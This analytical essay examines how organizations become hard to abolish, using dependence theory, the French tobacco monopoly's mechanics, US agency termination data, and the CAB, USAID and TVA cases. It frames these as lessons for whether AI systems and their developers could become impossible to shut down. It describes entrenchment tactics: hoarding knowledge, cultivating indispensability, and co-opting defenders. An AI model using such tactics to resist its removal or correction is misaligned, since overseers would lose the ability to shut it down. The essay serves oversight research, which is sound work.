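# How AI Systems and Their Makers Could Become Hard to Remove: Lessons from Organizations That Resisted Abolition

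## What makes an organization hard to abolish

Something is entrenched when those with the formal right to remove it judge that they would lose too much or face too much opposition by doing so. It may be a government agency, a subsidy, a military base, a piece of software or a single employee. Governments do close agencies and companies do drop suppliers, so survival alone is weak evidence of entrenchment. An agency is entrenched when the legislature could vote to close it and has reasons to, but does not because its members would lose more from the vote than they are willing to lose.

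The question matters for artificial intelligence because many plans for handling a dangerous AI system end with somebody shutting it down. Those plans are of little use if a shutdown would do more harm than anyone could accept.

Three mechanisms recur in cases of entrenchment. One is a dependent constituency, a group that would lose something if the organization were abolished and can act to prevent it. Patients of a closing clinic may lose a great deal, but they form such a constituency only if they can vote, sue, strike or turn out in large numbers at a public meeting. Organizations sometimes recruit such a group by giving it a share in their decisions, which the sociologist Philip Selznick called co-optation.

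Information control means holding knowledge that overseers need, so that they cannot judge, replace or safely oppose the holder. Indispensability means doing work that others need and that no available substitute can do in time. A government could replace almost any organization given ten years, but it could not replace its air traffic controllers within a few days.

The mechanisms overlap, since the only person who knows how a machine works is also the only one who can repair it. They still need separate names because they require different remedies. Writing the knowledge down ends information control but won't calm a constituency that already understands the situation and stands to lose money.

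### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power is a property of a relation between two actors, either of which may be a group. He objected to talking about power as though it were a trait like height. The same manager may dominate one colleague and give way to another, so saying that someone "has power" is empty unless the speaker adds over whom.

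Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. He then set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends on A more when B has a greater stake in what A provides, and less when B can get the same thing elsewhere. A home builder who needs a loan depends on the lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if there are many other lenders. An alternative reduces dependence less when the switching cost is high. The switching cost is the money, time and lost work needed to move from one supplier or system to another. If moving to a rival lender takes a year and heavy fees, that rival hardly reduces the builder's dependence at all.

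The formula can't be used for calculation as it stands, because Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left exactly how stake and alternatives combine as an empirical question. His evidence was also modest. He reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less the more other groups accepted them. Those experiments studied small groups, so extending their findings to ministries and armies is an argument by analogy, though one Emerson intended.

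Dependence usually runs both ways, so the same formula also gives B's power over A, and A's power advantage is the difference between the two. An agency depends on the legislature for its budget, for example, and the legislature depends on the agency to get cheques to voters. Two parties that depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Each can do the other serious harm, and they may keep each other in place for decades.

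Power in this sense is also a capacity that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other does not want to give. A legislature that has never tried to close an agency may not know how much it depends on that agency.

Since dependence has two ingredients and the relation has two sides, Emerson derived exactly four changes that move a lopsided relation back towards balance:

- B comes to want less of what A provides.
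- B finds other sources for it.
- A comes to want more from B, typically because B gives A status or honours.
- A loses alternatives to B, typically because the weaker parties combine and deal with A as one.

He distinguished these from cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts its own values until giving way no longer hurts, but the imbalance remains. Anyone who looks for entrenchment by counting complaints will miss this case, because the weaker party stops complaining even though it is still dependent.

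In 1971, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues proposed a related theory of why some departments in an organization gain more power than others. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* attributes a department's power to a combination of coping with uncertainty, centrality and lack of substitutes. Coping with uncertainty means dealing with events that others cannot predict and that would otherwise harm them. A department is more central the more others need its work and the sooner they would feel its absence. A department that combines all three controls a "strategic contingency", something that everyone else's work depends on.

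These factors matter in combination. A payroll office is central to any company, since everybody notices a missed payday, but its work is predictable and outside firms will do it for a fee, so payroll offices seldom run companies. Lack of substitutes is the same as the "alternatives" term in the 1962 rule, and centrality is close to "stake". Uncertainty is the new element, and it helps explain where dependence appears in organizations that have tried to eliminate it with rules.

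Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a 1989 recollection of the project, reports clear results from small breweries and then packaging factories, which the team chose because each had the same easily understood set of departments. In a later field study, *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version. Critics had faulted earlier "contingency" models of organizations for neglecting the processes by which people gain and use power, and Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the new theory is open to the same criticism. It is probably safest to use the theory as a checklist for finding dependence and to rely on it less for predicting who will win a given fight.

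### The mechanics of the French tobacco monopoly

Hickson traced the idea to a textbook footnote announcing a forthcoming book by the French sociologist Michel Crozier. The book appeared in 1963, and its best-known case is a state industrial monopoly that Crozier did not name. Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, identifies it as SEITA, which made Gauloises and Gitanes cigarettes and ran 14 factories from a head office in Paris. A typical workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers and 60 to 120 production workers, four-fifths of them women. Shop chiefs supervised production.

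On paper, the rules left almost nothing to fight about. Officials in Paris set the production norms. Workers were assigned to machines by seniority, and staff entered each grade by competitive examination. A shop chief could not reward a good worker, and even the factory director could not hire or dismiss anyone.

Machines still often broke down because the raw material varied. According to Crozier's *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of the book, lost output counted against the operators if a stoppage lasted more than an hour and a half, and they had to work harder to catch up. In longer stoppages, management sent them to another workshop to do unpopular jobs at lower pay, or reassigned posts by seniority, which upset whole teams. Kuty adds that operators received full pay only if they reached 85 percent of the norm, whatever had caused the shortfall.

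Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept it that way by removing the plans and maintenance instructions from the workshops. Manuals existed at head office, but Crozier's researchers found no written instructions for adjusting or repairing any type of machine in any of the three factories they studied. Mechanics learned the settings from older colleagues, a slow apprenticeship that discouraged recruits who had worked elsewhere in industry. The one offence the mechanics would not forgive was an operator adjusting her own machine.

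Both theories fit the case closely. In the 1962 theory's terms, the operators had a large stake in quick repairs, because their pay and positions depended on them, and they had no alternative to their assigned mechanic. In the 1971 theory's terms, the mechanics coped with the only serious uncertainty left in the factory, their work was central because a stopped machine caused problems within two hours, and no one could replace them because the manuals were missing. The mechanics had partly created that last advantage themselves. Crozier noted that other factories in France and abroad handled comparable breakdowns much better and did not treat them as a crucial problem, so the machinery alone had not made the mechanics so important.

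Kuty retells an episode that shows what this meant for the people nominally in charge. A new shop chief, trained in private industry, watched a mechanic declare a breakdown serious and call for production to stop. The chief looked for himself, found a minor fault, traced it to poor upkeep of one part and demanded a punishment. The factory's technical engineer refused to hear him, saying that shop chiefs were not competent in technical matters. The director thanked the chief warmly for his zeal, but told him there was not enough proof and advised him to drop it. The director later explained that a sanction would have brought the whole maintenance service out on strike and paralysed the plant, and that Paris would not have backed him against the unions over such a small and ambiguous matter. The shop chief soon left the monopoly.

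All three mechanisms appear in this one refusal. The mechanics' monopoly of technical knowledge made proof hard to get, their indispensability would have made a strike ruinous, and the engineer and the unions were ready to defend them. The strike never took place, so the story records only the director's prediction, and he had an interest in making his caution look wise. Nobody was trying to abolish the maintenance service either. But the director's belief that he would lose was enough to stop him from disciplining one careless mechanic, and a director in that position is unlikely to get far with a plan to replace the whole department.

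The operators could have formed what the 1962 theory calls a coalition with the director. According to Crozier, they considered breaking with the mechanics and joining the foremen and management only as a last resort. The mechanics led the union, and a strike was sure to succeed with them and very likely to fail without them. The operators also credited the alliance with their seniority rules and good conditions. They resented depending on the mechanics but put up with it because they valued the protection. The alliance also limited what the mechanics could do. The mechanics knew that their influence had no official standing, and the operators' steady grumbling kept them from pushing too far.

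In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier concludes from the case that where nearly everything is predictable, whoever controls a remaining source of uncertainty has power over everyone it affects, and that this "parallel power increases in direct ratio to its rarity". This makes the problem hard to solve with rules. Each new regulation elsewhere in the factory made the breakdowns stand out more. The resulting resentment led to demands for still more rules and more decisions in Paris, which strengthened the mechanics again.

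### Why a small group can beat a large one

The people who suffered from the mechanics' position greatly outnumbered them, but small groups with much at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little to gain. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in the 1960s. A benefit such as a lower tax or a preserved subsidy goes to every member of a group, whether or not that member helped to win it, so each would prefer that someone else pay for the campaign. But one member will pay alone if his share of the gain exceeds the whole cost.

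Suppose a subsidy programme costs ten million taxpayers $5 a year each, or $50 million in total. It pays 500 firms $80,000 each, or $40 million, and spends the other $10 million on administration. Society as a whole would be better off without it. A campaign to either save or end the programme costs $60,000.

- Any one of the 500 firms could pay for the entire defence and still come out $20,000 ahead.
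- A taxpayer who paid for the entire attack would spend $60,000 to save $5. Covering the bill would take 12,000 taxpayers, each giving up a full year's saving, and each would do better to let the others pay.

Olson's condition generalizes this point. A group member will act alone when their fraction of the group's total gain (F) is greater than the cost of acting (C) divided by that total gain (V). For a firm, F is 0.2 percent and C/V is 0.15 percent, so the firm acts. For a taxpayer, F is 0.00001 percent and C/V is 0.12 percent, so the taxpayer does not.

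The number of firms in the small group and how evenly they share the money also matter. If the same $40 million were divided among 1,000 firms, no firm would pay to defend the programme alone, though two could split the cost. When one firm receives far more than the others, it tends to pay most of the cost while the others benefit and contribute little. Anyone judging how hard a programme will be to close should therefore look at how much its largest beneficiary receives before looking at the total.

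The argument has exceptions. It assumes that people weigh only their own gain and act without bargaining. Large groups do organize when membership also brings a private benefit. Where only small groups organize, though, the effect may build up over time. Olson expected them to lobby for privileges that benefit them and hurt the public. According to Econlib's summary of his later work, he also expected more such lobbies to appear as a country ages.

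A programme can create its own defenders. The political scientist Paul Pierson, who studied attempts to cut the welfare state under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, helped establish the idea of policy feedback, which is that a policy changes the politics that decide its future. The usual example is a public pension. Before it begins, its future recipients are scattered and few think of themselves as pensioners. Once payments start, people plan their retirement around them and save less themselves. They also share an interest in protecting the pension, which gives them a reason to join an association that defends it. AARP, the largest American lobby for older people, was founded in 1958, more than two decades after Congress created Social Security. It also attracts members with discounts and insurance, the kind of private benefits that allow a very large group to organize.

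Policy feedback thus increases dependence through both terms in the 1962 rule. People's stake in a benefit grows as they build their lives on it, and they have fewer alternatives because they stop maintaining them. Abolition that would have met little resistance in a programme's first year may be close to impossible in its twentieth, even if the programme has not improved.

### Earned support and cultivated dependence

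None of this makes a popular programme suspect. A good hospital earns public support by treating people well, and the difficulty of closing it reflects its real value. Cultivated dependence is dependence that someone deliberately created or deepened, rather than the kind that follows from usefulness alone. The tobacco mechanics had some of each. Their repairs were useful, but they also hid the manuals, which served only to keep anyone else from doing the work.

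A rough test of whether an organization has earned its users' support is whether they would stay if they could leave without difficulty. If they would leave, their loyalty comes from the difficulty of switching, and it makes sense to ask who created that difficulty. The test is not always conclusive. For example, a supplier that offers a service below cost until its customers have reorganized their work around it is helping them and encouraging their dependence at the same time.

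The distinction between cultivated dependence and earned support helps in choosing a remedy, but not in predicting how painful a removal will be. People who lose a service they depend on suffer the same loss however the dependence arose. Where someone has cultivated the dependence by suppressing alternatives, restoring those alternatives harms mainly whoever suppressed them. Putting copies of the head-office manuals in every workshop, for example, would not have hurt the operators. Where the support was earned, removal destroys something of value, so those who want it need to offer a replacement.

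Entrenchment can also come about without anyone cultivating it. Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with, and who play as equals until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the other less, and slowly comes to dominate, "without any of these parties necessarily 'understanding' what is going on".

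Some of the dependence in the tobacco case was also unplanned, even though the mechanics were secretive. The officials in Paris who tied wages to output presumably did not mean to strengthen the maintenance service, but their rule did so every time a machine stopped. Crozier also thought that people at every level of an organization feel a nearly irresistible urge to become indispensable and to keep quiet about how their own jobs work. That urge is far from a plan to escape control, so an investigator who looks only for plots will miss most of the dependence that makes removal hard.

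### A model, a supplier, or the use of AI at all

Entrenchment needs no intention, so the idea applies both to software that has no aims and to any future AI systems that do. "Removing an AI" can mean several things. If a hospital uses a language model to draft letters for patients going home, someone might want to remove that model, the company behind it, or the practice of having AI write the letters. The company that trains a model is its developer, and whoever puts the model to use in a product or organization, here the hospital, is its deployer.

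| What goes | Who can usually remove it | What stays | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The developer | The supplier and the use of AI | The developer's next model |
| One supplier | The hospital, or a government that bars the supplier | The use of AI | A competitor's model |
| The use of AI for the task | The hospital, or a legislature | The task | Staff who write the letters themselves |

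Dependence falls when there are alternatives, and the alternatives differ from row to row. A single model often has a close substitute, because its developer has trained a successor. Users may still prefer the old model, and software tuned to it may work less well with the new one, but the hospital can still send its letters. A supplier is harder to leave if the hospital has built its records system around that supplier's product, and easier if competitors sell a compatible one. Ending the use of AI altogether requires people who have the time and still know how to do the work. If the hospital has cut their posts, or trained a generation of doctors who have never written such a letter, rebuilding that capacity may take years.

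A remedy in one row can also worsen the problem in another. Competition among suppliers reduces dependence on each of them, so it is the obvious remedy for a complacent developer. But it also makes AI cheaper and its supply more dependable, which gives the hospital less reason to keep staff who can work without it. A hospital with five interchangeable suppliers could drop any one of them within a week, but if all five models turned out to share a fault, it would have no staff left who could write the letters themselves.

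## How often government agencies are abolished

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies are almost never abolished. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, two influential writers on American bureaucracy, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that an agency becomes safer as it ages because its ties to the people it serves grow stronger. Policy feedback suggests much the same. Anyone can check the claim against the US government's lists of its agencies, and the first person to do so seemed to confirm it.

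### Kaufman's two lists

For *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, listed 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and checked how many still existed in 1973. Only 27 had disappeared, which is 15 percent in fifty years, or about one agency in 300 each year. *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason, interpreted Kaufman's answer to his title question as yes.

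Kaufman himself was more careful. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), he called the work a pilot and admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". He compared a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973, which left out any agency that opened and closed between those years. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal bodies that began between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, so they would not appear on either list.

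The 1923 list also left out agencies that had already failed by then, and many of the agencies it included did work that any state needs. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) adds that Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones.

### Following agencies from their first year

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He took the start and end dates of 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997 from the official directory, the *United States Government Manual*. He left out advisory commissions, bodies shared with other countries, and educational and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 no longer existed. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of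 his article. The total number of agencies still grew, because new ones opened faster than old ones closed.

A share like this depends on how long each agency is observed. The data follow an agency created in 1995 for only two years, while they follow one created in 1946 for more than fifty. Researchers therefore prefer the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency dies in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, so 251 deaths come to about 3.8 percent a year. That is more than ten times the rate implied by Kaufman's lists.

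To find out which agencies ran the greatest risk, Lewis used a Cox hazard model, a standard tool in medical research on survival. It splits an agency's hazard into a baseline that depends only on age and a multiplier that depends on circumstances:

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

Each x is a number that describes the agency or the year, such as 1 if Congress created the agency by statute and 0 if not. Each b is a coefficient that Lewis estimated. The coefficient for creation by statute is -0.73, which multiplies the hazard by e^-0.73, or 0.48, so a statutory agency has about half the hazard of one that the executive branch set up on its own authority. Positive coefficients give multipliers above 1, which raise the hazard.

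The table below applies four of these multipliers to an imaginary agency with a hazard of 4 percent a year, close to the average in the data. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(-hazard × t).

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Multiplier | Yearly hazard | Ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | | 1 | 4% | 67% |
| Created by statute | -0.73 | 0.48 | 1.9% | 82% |
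| Designed to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 | 14.7% | 23% |
| Unfriendly president | 0.52 | 1.7 | 6.7% | 51% |
| Unified government | 0.67 | 2.0 | 7.8% | 46% |

An "unfriendly" president is one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Government is "unified" when one party holds both the presidency and Congress. The figures in the last two rows apply only if the situation lasts all ten years, which it seldom does.

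The multipliers also combine. A statutory agency that faces an unfriendly president and a unified government has a hazard of 0.48 × 1.7 × 2.0, or about 1.6 times the baseline, so the two political risks together outweigh the protection of statute. The hazard is greatest when an agency created under one party's unified control later comes under the other's. Lewis puts this increase at 236 percent, to about 3.4 times the starting level, but he appears to have added the separate percentages. They should be multiplied in this model, which gives nearly five times the starting level.

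An agency's size made no clear difference to its risk of being abolished. Lewis expected large agencies to be safer because more people work for and depend on them. As a proxy for size, he used whether an agency had a separate line in the federal budget. The coefficient was -0.14 with a standard error of 0.13, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He got the same result with actual budget figures, though he had those for only 247 agencies.

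That is weak evidence against the idea that a big enough clientele makes an agency safe. By Olson's argument, resistance depends less on the size of a budget than on how it is divided, and Lewis had no measure of who benefited from each agency or how well they had organized. His results show that agencies are often abolished and that politics affects when, but not how many of the abolished agencies had strong defenders.

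The figure for statutes may overstate how much a statute itself protects an agency, because Congress may pass laws to create the agencies that already have the most support and leave the rest to executive orders. Among the 63 New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, those created by law also lasted longer, averaging 37 years against 23 for the others. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged less than nine years.

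Agencies can also close while the party that created them is in power. Of the New Deal agencies that closed, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. Many existed to deal with an emergency. The eight relief organizations among them lasted about eight years on average, by which time the Depression was over.

### What counts as a death

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Bureau of Mines. Within three months the bureau was gone, more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs, and most of its work had stopped. The same Congress ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. It also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, and created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. Lewis treats all three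 as examples of agencies that were not immortal, although most of the work ended only at the Bureau of Mines.

Researchers have to decide for themselves which changes count as abolition, because the government's own list, the United States Government Manual's *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* (1996), combines all three kinds of change. Lewis excluded simple name changes and agencies that moved whole into a larger one. He counted an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, suggest that Kaufman's choices may have overstated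 how durable agencies are, while Lewis's may have understated it.

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) explains that the counting rules reflect two views of what researchers should look for. Researchers who study political control treat every restructuring as a decision by politicians about an organization, so even a new name may count as an ending. In 1998, for example, the Dutch government changed the name of its air traffic agency from "security" to "control", which on this view ended one phase and began another. Researchers who study the organization itself would see this as adaptation and count an ending only when the agency disbanded. The first view therefore tends to produce higher termination rates than the second.

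A second review, by Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) in *Organizational Demography*, compared eleven studies from several countries. The share of organizations that died ranged from 37 to 75 percent, with an average of 54 percent. The review also gives an average of about 1.5 percent a year, compared with the 3.8 percent above. This lower figure understates the yearly risk for organizations that arrived after a study's start, because the reviewers divided each share by the full length of the study, as though every organization had existed from the beginning.

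In *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, Glor (2013) gathered 33 studies of organizational mortality and expected private firms to have the highest death rate. But after she excluded unsuitable studies and groups with unusually high mortality, such as newly founded cooperatives, the US federal government had the highest average rate. Her definition of death may explain part of this result, because she counted an organization as dead when it disappeared from the record, and governments often rename and merge agencies.

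Abolishing an organization is different from ending its work, just as removing an AI supplier is different from ending the use of AI. When an agency's work is transferred to another body, the agency loses its leaders, its name and its control of a budget. Its clients may hardly notice, because somebody else now sends the cheques, so they have less reason to fight the change. High abolition rates therefore show that governments can often remove an organization, but they are much weaker evidence that governments can give up its function.

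### Why the risk rises and then falls

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued against two expectations about how an agency's risk of abolition changes with age. Downs expected the risk to be highest just after the agency's creation and to fall from then on. Scholars who study how politicians design agencies had reason to expect the risk to start low and rise, since an agency's creators are still in power in its first years and lose power later.

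In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be competent and loyal. Good performance attracts little attention, so most of the evidence comes from occasional disasters and scandals, each of which makes the politician think worse of the agency. Abolition is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so it is worth waiting for more evidence. The politician closes the agency only when the expected harm from keeping it exceeds the cost of closing it by enough to make up for the lost chance to learn more.

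This produces a hazard of abolition that starts near zero, because there is no evidence yet. It rises as bad agencies accumulate failures, then falls once most of them have been abolished. An agency that seldom fails may never reach the threshold for abolition.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on a revised version of the 1946-1997 data that excluded temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies in it, 227 had been terminated. The hazard rose and then fell, though the fall is clearer than the rise. A simple plot puts the peak at about five years, the fitted curves put it between five and twelve, and a model with a separate term for each year of age puts it at year two or year five. That last model assumes the least about the shape of the curve, and in it the difference between the first year and the fifth is only borderline statistically significant.

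The model produces that decline even if agencies don't entrench themselves as they age, because the worst agencies are abolished first and the sounder ones remain. Both effects may occur at once, and data on ages alone can't separate them. Researchers would also need to follow each agency's support over time, which Carpenter and Lewis say would be useful but very laborious, since their data cover more than 6,000 agency-years.

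Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the deficit was large, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. When the budget balance was about $100 billion better, in 1995 dollars, the hazard of closure was roughly 50 percent higher. They attribute this to the upfront cost of closure. The government has to pay severance, move staff, set up a replacement for any duties that remain, and often win over the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cited an official estimate that an earlier plan would have saved only $3.5 million, mostly by removing her own office. She was defending her department, but most of its programmes would have had to continue somewhere.

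Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge another possible explanation. Governments with money to spare may create large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, so some of the extra deaths in surplus years could be mergers. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank and was no longer significant in their Cox model, though it came close to significance in two other models.

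Studies elsewhere also disagree. According to a comparison by Kuipers and colleagues, James and colleagues found more closures under budget pressure, while two other studies found no effect. Greasley and Hanretty found that the effect depended on who governed: right-wing governments closed more bodies in normal times, but left-wing governments closed more when debt was high. The evidence seems to show that the upfront cost of removing an organization can protect it, but not that a deficit usually does.

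### What threatened organizations do

Kaufman also thought that agencies under threat would have strong reasons to react. Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues tested this in *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats* (2020), using a reform that merged Norwegian municipalities. A municipality that merges ceases to exist as a separate body. Municipalities under threat responded with a last-minute burst of spending, which the researchers call hoarding.

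A small municipality that expects to merge with a larger one has an incentive to borrow first. Suppose a municipality of 5,000 people expects to merge with one of 45,000, and it borrows to build a swimming pool. If the merger goes ahead and everyone in the new municipality shares the debt equally, the original residents get a pool in their own town and pay a tenth of its price.

A follow-up study, *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger* (Askim, Houlberg and Klausen, 2022), found that Norwegian municipalities began to loosen their budgets before they knew whether they would merge, even when they wanted to merge. This makes it hard to see the spending as resistance. It can still cause trouble, because the successor has to pay for it. A government bureau might react quite differently, since municipalities have elected councils, residents and the power to borrow. The lesson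 for reformers is probably that a long gap between announcing a removal and carrying it out gives the organization time to make the removal more expensive.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Two American cases show how an agency with real defenders can still be abolished. Congress set up an airline regulator in 1938, called the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1940. It decided which airlines could fly which routes between states and approved their fares. In forty years it let no new company join the major "trunk" airlines.

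Most of the big airlines wanted to keep the Civil Aeronautics Board because it protected them from competitors. So did the unions of pilots and mechanics, whose members earned good wages in the protected industry, and many small towns that feared losing their flights. Concentrated groups with this much money at stake usually win.

The airlines' campaign against deregulation failed for several reasons. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control and often charged about half as much for trips of similar length, so passengers could see that fares could be lower. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized the comparison in hearings in 1975, and presidents from both parties took up the cause. The airlines then split when United, the largest, supported deregulation. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as the board's chairman.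 Kahn used the board's existing powers to allow cheaper fares and more competition, so the airlines were already losing the protection they were fighting to keep.

To win over some opponents, Congress also guaranteed small towns subsidized flights for ten years in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The act phased in the change, so the board lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the start of 1985. Carpenter and Lewis mention the board as an agency that budget cuts had arguably made ineffective before it formally ended.

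The Civil Aeronautics Board's main function, control of domestic fares and routes, ended. The Department of Transportation took over what remained, including international routes, consumer complaints and the subsidy for air service to small towns. That subsidy was a concession that had helped to get the Board abolished. It was meant to last ten years, but it gained defenders of its own and Congress later made it permanent.

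The reformers won because they broke up the board's constituency, compensated part of it and could point to airlines that already managed without the board. Partisan hostility can't explain the outcome, since Democrats held the presidency and Congress both when the board was created and when Congress voted to end it.

### USAID

The US Agency for International Development, the main American foreign aid agency, closed much faster. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and Congress established it in law in 1998. At the start of 2025 it employed more than 10,000 people. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid, and within weeks officials had stopped most payments, closed the headquarters and put most of the staff on leave. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes.

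Democrats in Congress, staff unions, aid charities and contractors defended the agency, and former presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama praised its work. Its supporters sued and won some early rulings, but none of the cases brought the agency back. The Supreme Court left in place an order to pay contractors for work they had already done. A federal judge in Maryland found that officials had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling the agency, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later.

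Most of the people who depended on USAID lived abroad and could not vote in American elections, so they did not form a dependent constituency, even though they had much to lose. Contractors and charities could defend the agency, but many relied on it for their income and had to lay off staff as soon as the payments stopped. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and few Republicans who had supported aid in the past were willing to fight for the agency. Some from farming states tried to save a programme that bought American crops for food aid by proposing to move it to the Department of Agriculture.

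Speed also mattered, because courts take months and an organization that has lost its staff, offices and contracts is hard to rebuild even if it wins. In Lewis's data, agencies with legal protection were less likely to be abolished, but that protection depends on the president waiting for Congress to act, and this president did not. The case otherwise fits Lewis's findings well. The agency was created under a unified Democratic government and faced a unified Republican one, which was the most dangerous combination he found. Neither its age of 63 years nor a very large deficit protected it.

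On 1 July 2025 the State Department took over USAID's remaining programmes, although Congress had not passed a law abolishing the agency. Later that month Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid at the president's request, after Republican senators insisted on sparing $400 million for work against HIV. Most of the cancelled programmes had no successor. Many clinics that had relied on American money had no other funder and cut their services or shut, whereas airline passengers could still buy tickets after the Civil Aeronautics Board closed.

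## The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local allies

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had more effective defenders than the Civil Aeronautics Board or USAID. It gained them within about two years of its creation by giving them control over part of its work.

Congress created the TVA, a corporation owned by the US government, in 1933 to control floods on the Tennessee River, generate cheap electricity, make fertilizer and develop a poor region that covers parts of seven southern states. It is now the country's largest public utility. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income* that its revenue was $10 billion for the first nine months of the fiscal year.

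Much of what social scientists know about how the TVA won its allies comes from *TVA and the Grass Roots*, which Philip Selznick published in 1949 after about a year of research among the agency's staff.

### A newcomer on other people's territory

*TVA and Power Politics* (Wildavsky, 1961) reports that the TVA bill passed the Senate by 63 votes to 20 and the House by 258 to 112. Its opponents kept fighting. Private power companies sued, and one of them, the Tennessee Electric Power Company, took its case to the Supreme Court, lost, and had to sell its assets to the TVA. Congress then held a long investigation.

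Rival agencies wanted the new TVA's soil conservation work and parks, and Interior Secretary Harold Ickes tried to bring its work into his own department, according to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee wanted TVA jobs for his supporters. TIME's *TVA's Triumph* recounts that he failed because the agency insisted on hiring by merit.

The TVA could have made another set of enemies by sending its own experts to farmers. Each state in the valley already had a land-grant college, a public institution that taught agriculture with federal support. The colleges' extension services kept an agent in nearly every county to advise farmers. These agents had helped organize the local farm bureaus that made up the American Farm Bureau Federation, the strongest farm lobby in Washington. The TVA's experts would have competed with all of these groups.

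The TVA's three directors soon divided the work among themselves. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, was an engineer and took the dams, though according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, he cared more about "human engineering" than civil engineering. David Lilienthal, a lawyer, took electric power. Harcourt Morgan, no relation to the chairman, took agriculture. He was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture, and he handed the farm programme to the colleges.

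Under a 1934 agreement, the TVA made phosphate fertilizer and the county agents arranged for selected farmers to try it. These "test-demonstration" farmers got the fertilizer for little more than the cost of transport. In exchange, they followed a plan for the whole farm, kept records and let their neighbours see the results. The TVA paid for extra agents, whom the colleges chose and supervised. It also staffed its agricultural department largely with people from the colleges, and Selznick found that these staff represented the colleges' interests in arguments inside the agency.

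The colleges therefore gained money and staff, and kept a potential competitor away from their farmers. In return, they and the Farm Bureau vouched for the TVA in the valley and defended it in Washington. Neither side hid that both benefited. Ball's *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, the colleges' own appraisal, discusses the "mutual advantages" of the arrangement.

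Gilbert (1996), in *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy*, describes a farm planning project that the Department of Agriculture expanded in 1938. The Farm Bureau saw the project as a threat to its own control of farm policy, and by mid-1942 a coalition of midwestern Republicans and southern Democrats in Congress had cut off the project's funding. The TVA avoided this outcome. The comparison is loose, because the planners had no dams or cheap electricity to offer, but it does show that the Farm Bureau's support was valuable.

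### Formal and informal co-optation

The bargain with the colleges was Selznick's main example of co-optation. He described co-optation as "a means of averting threats" to an organization's stability or existence (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). He divided it into two kinds according to what the outsiders receive.

In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders the appearance of authority, and often some of the routine work, but keeps making the decisions itself. This helps when the organization lacks public acceptance or needs to reach many people. In informal co-optation, the organization shares real power with a group that could otherwise harm it. Both sides usually keep quiet about this arrangement, since a public agency would lose standing if it admitted that outsiders were making its policy.

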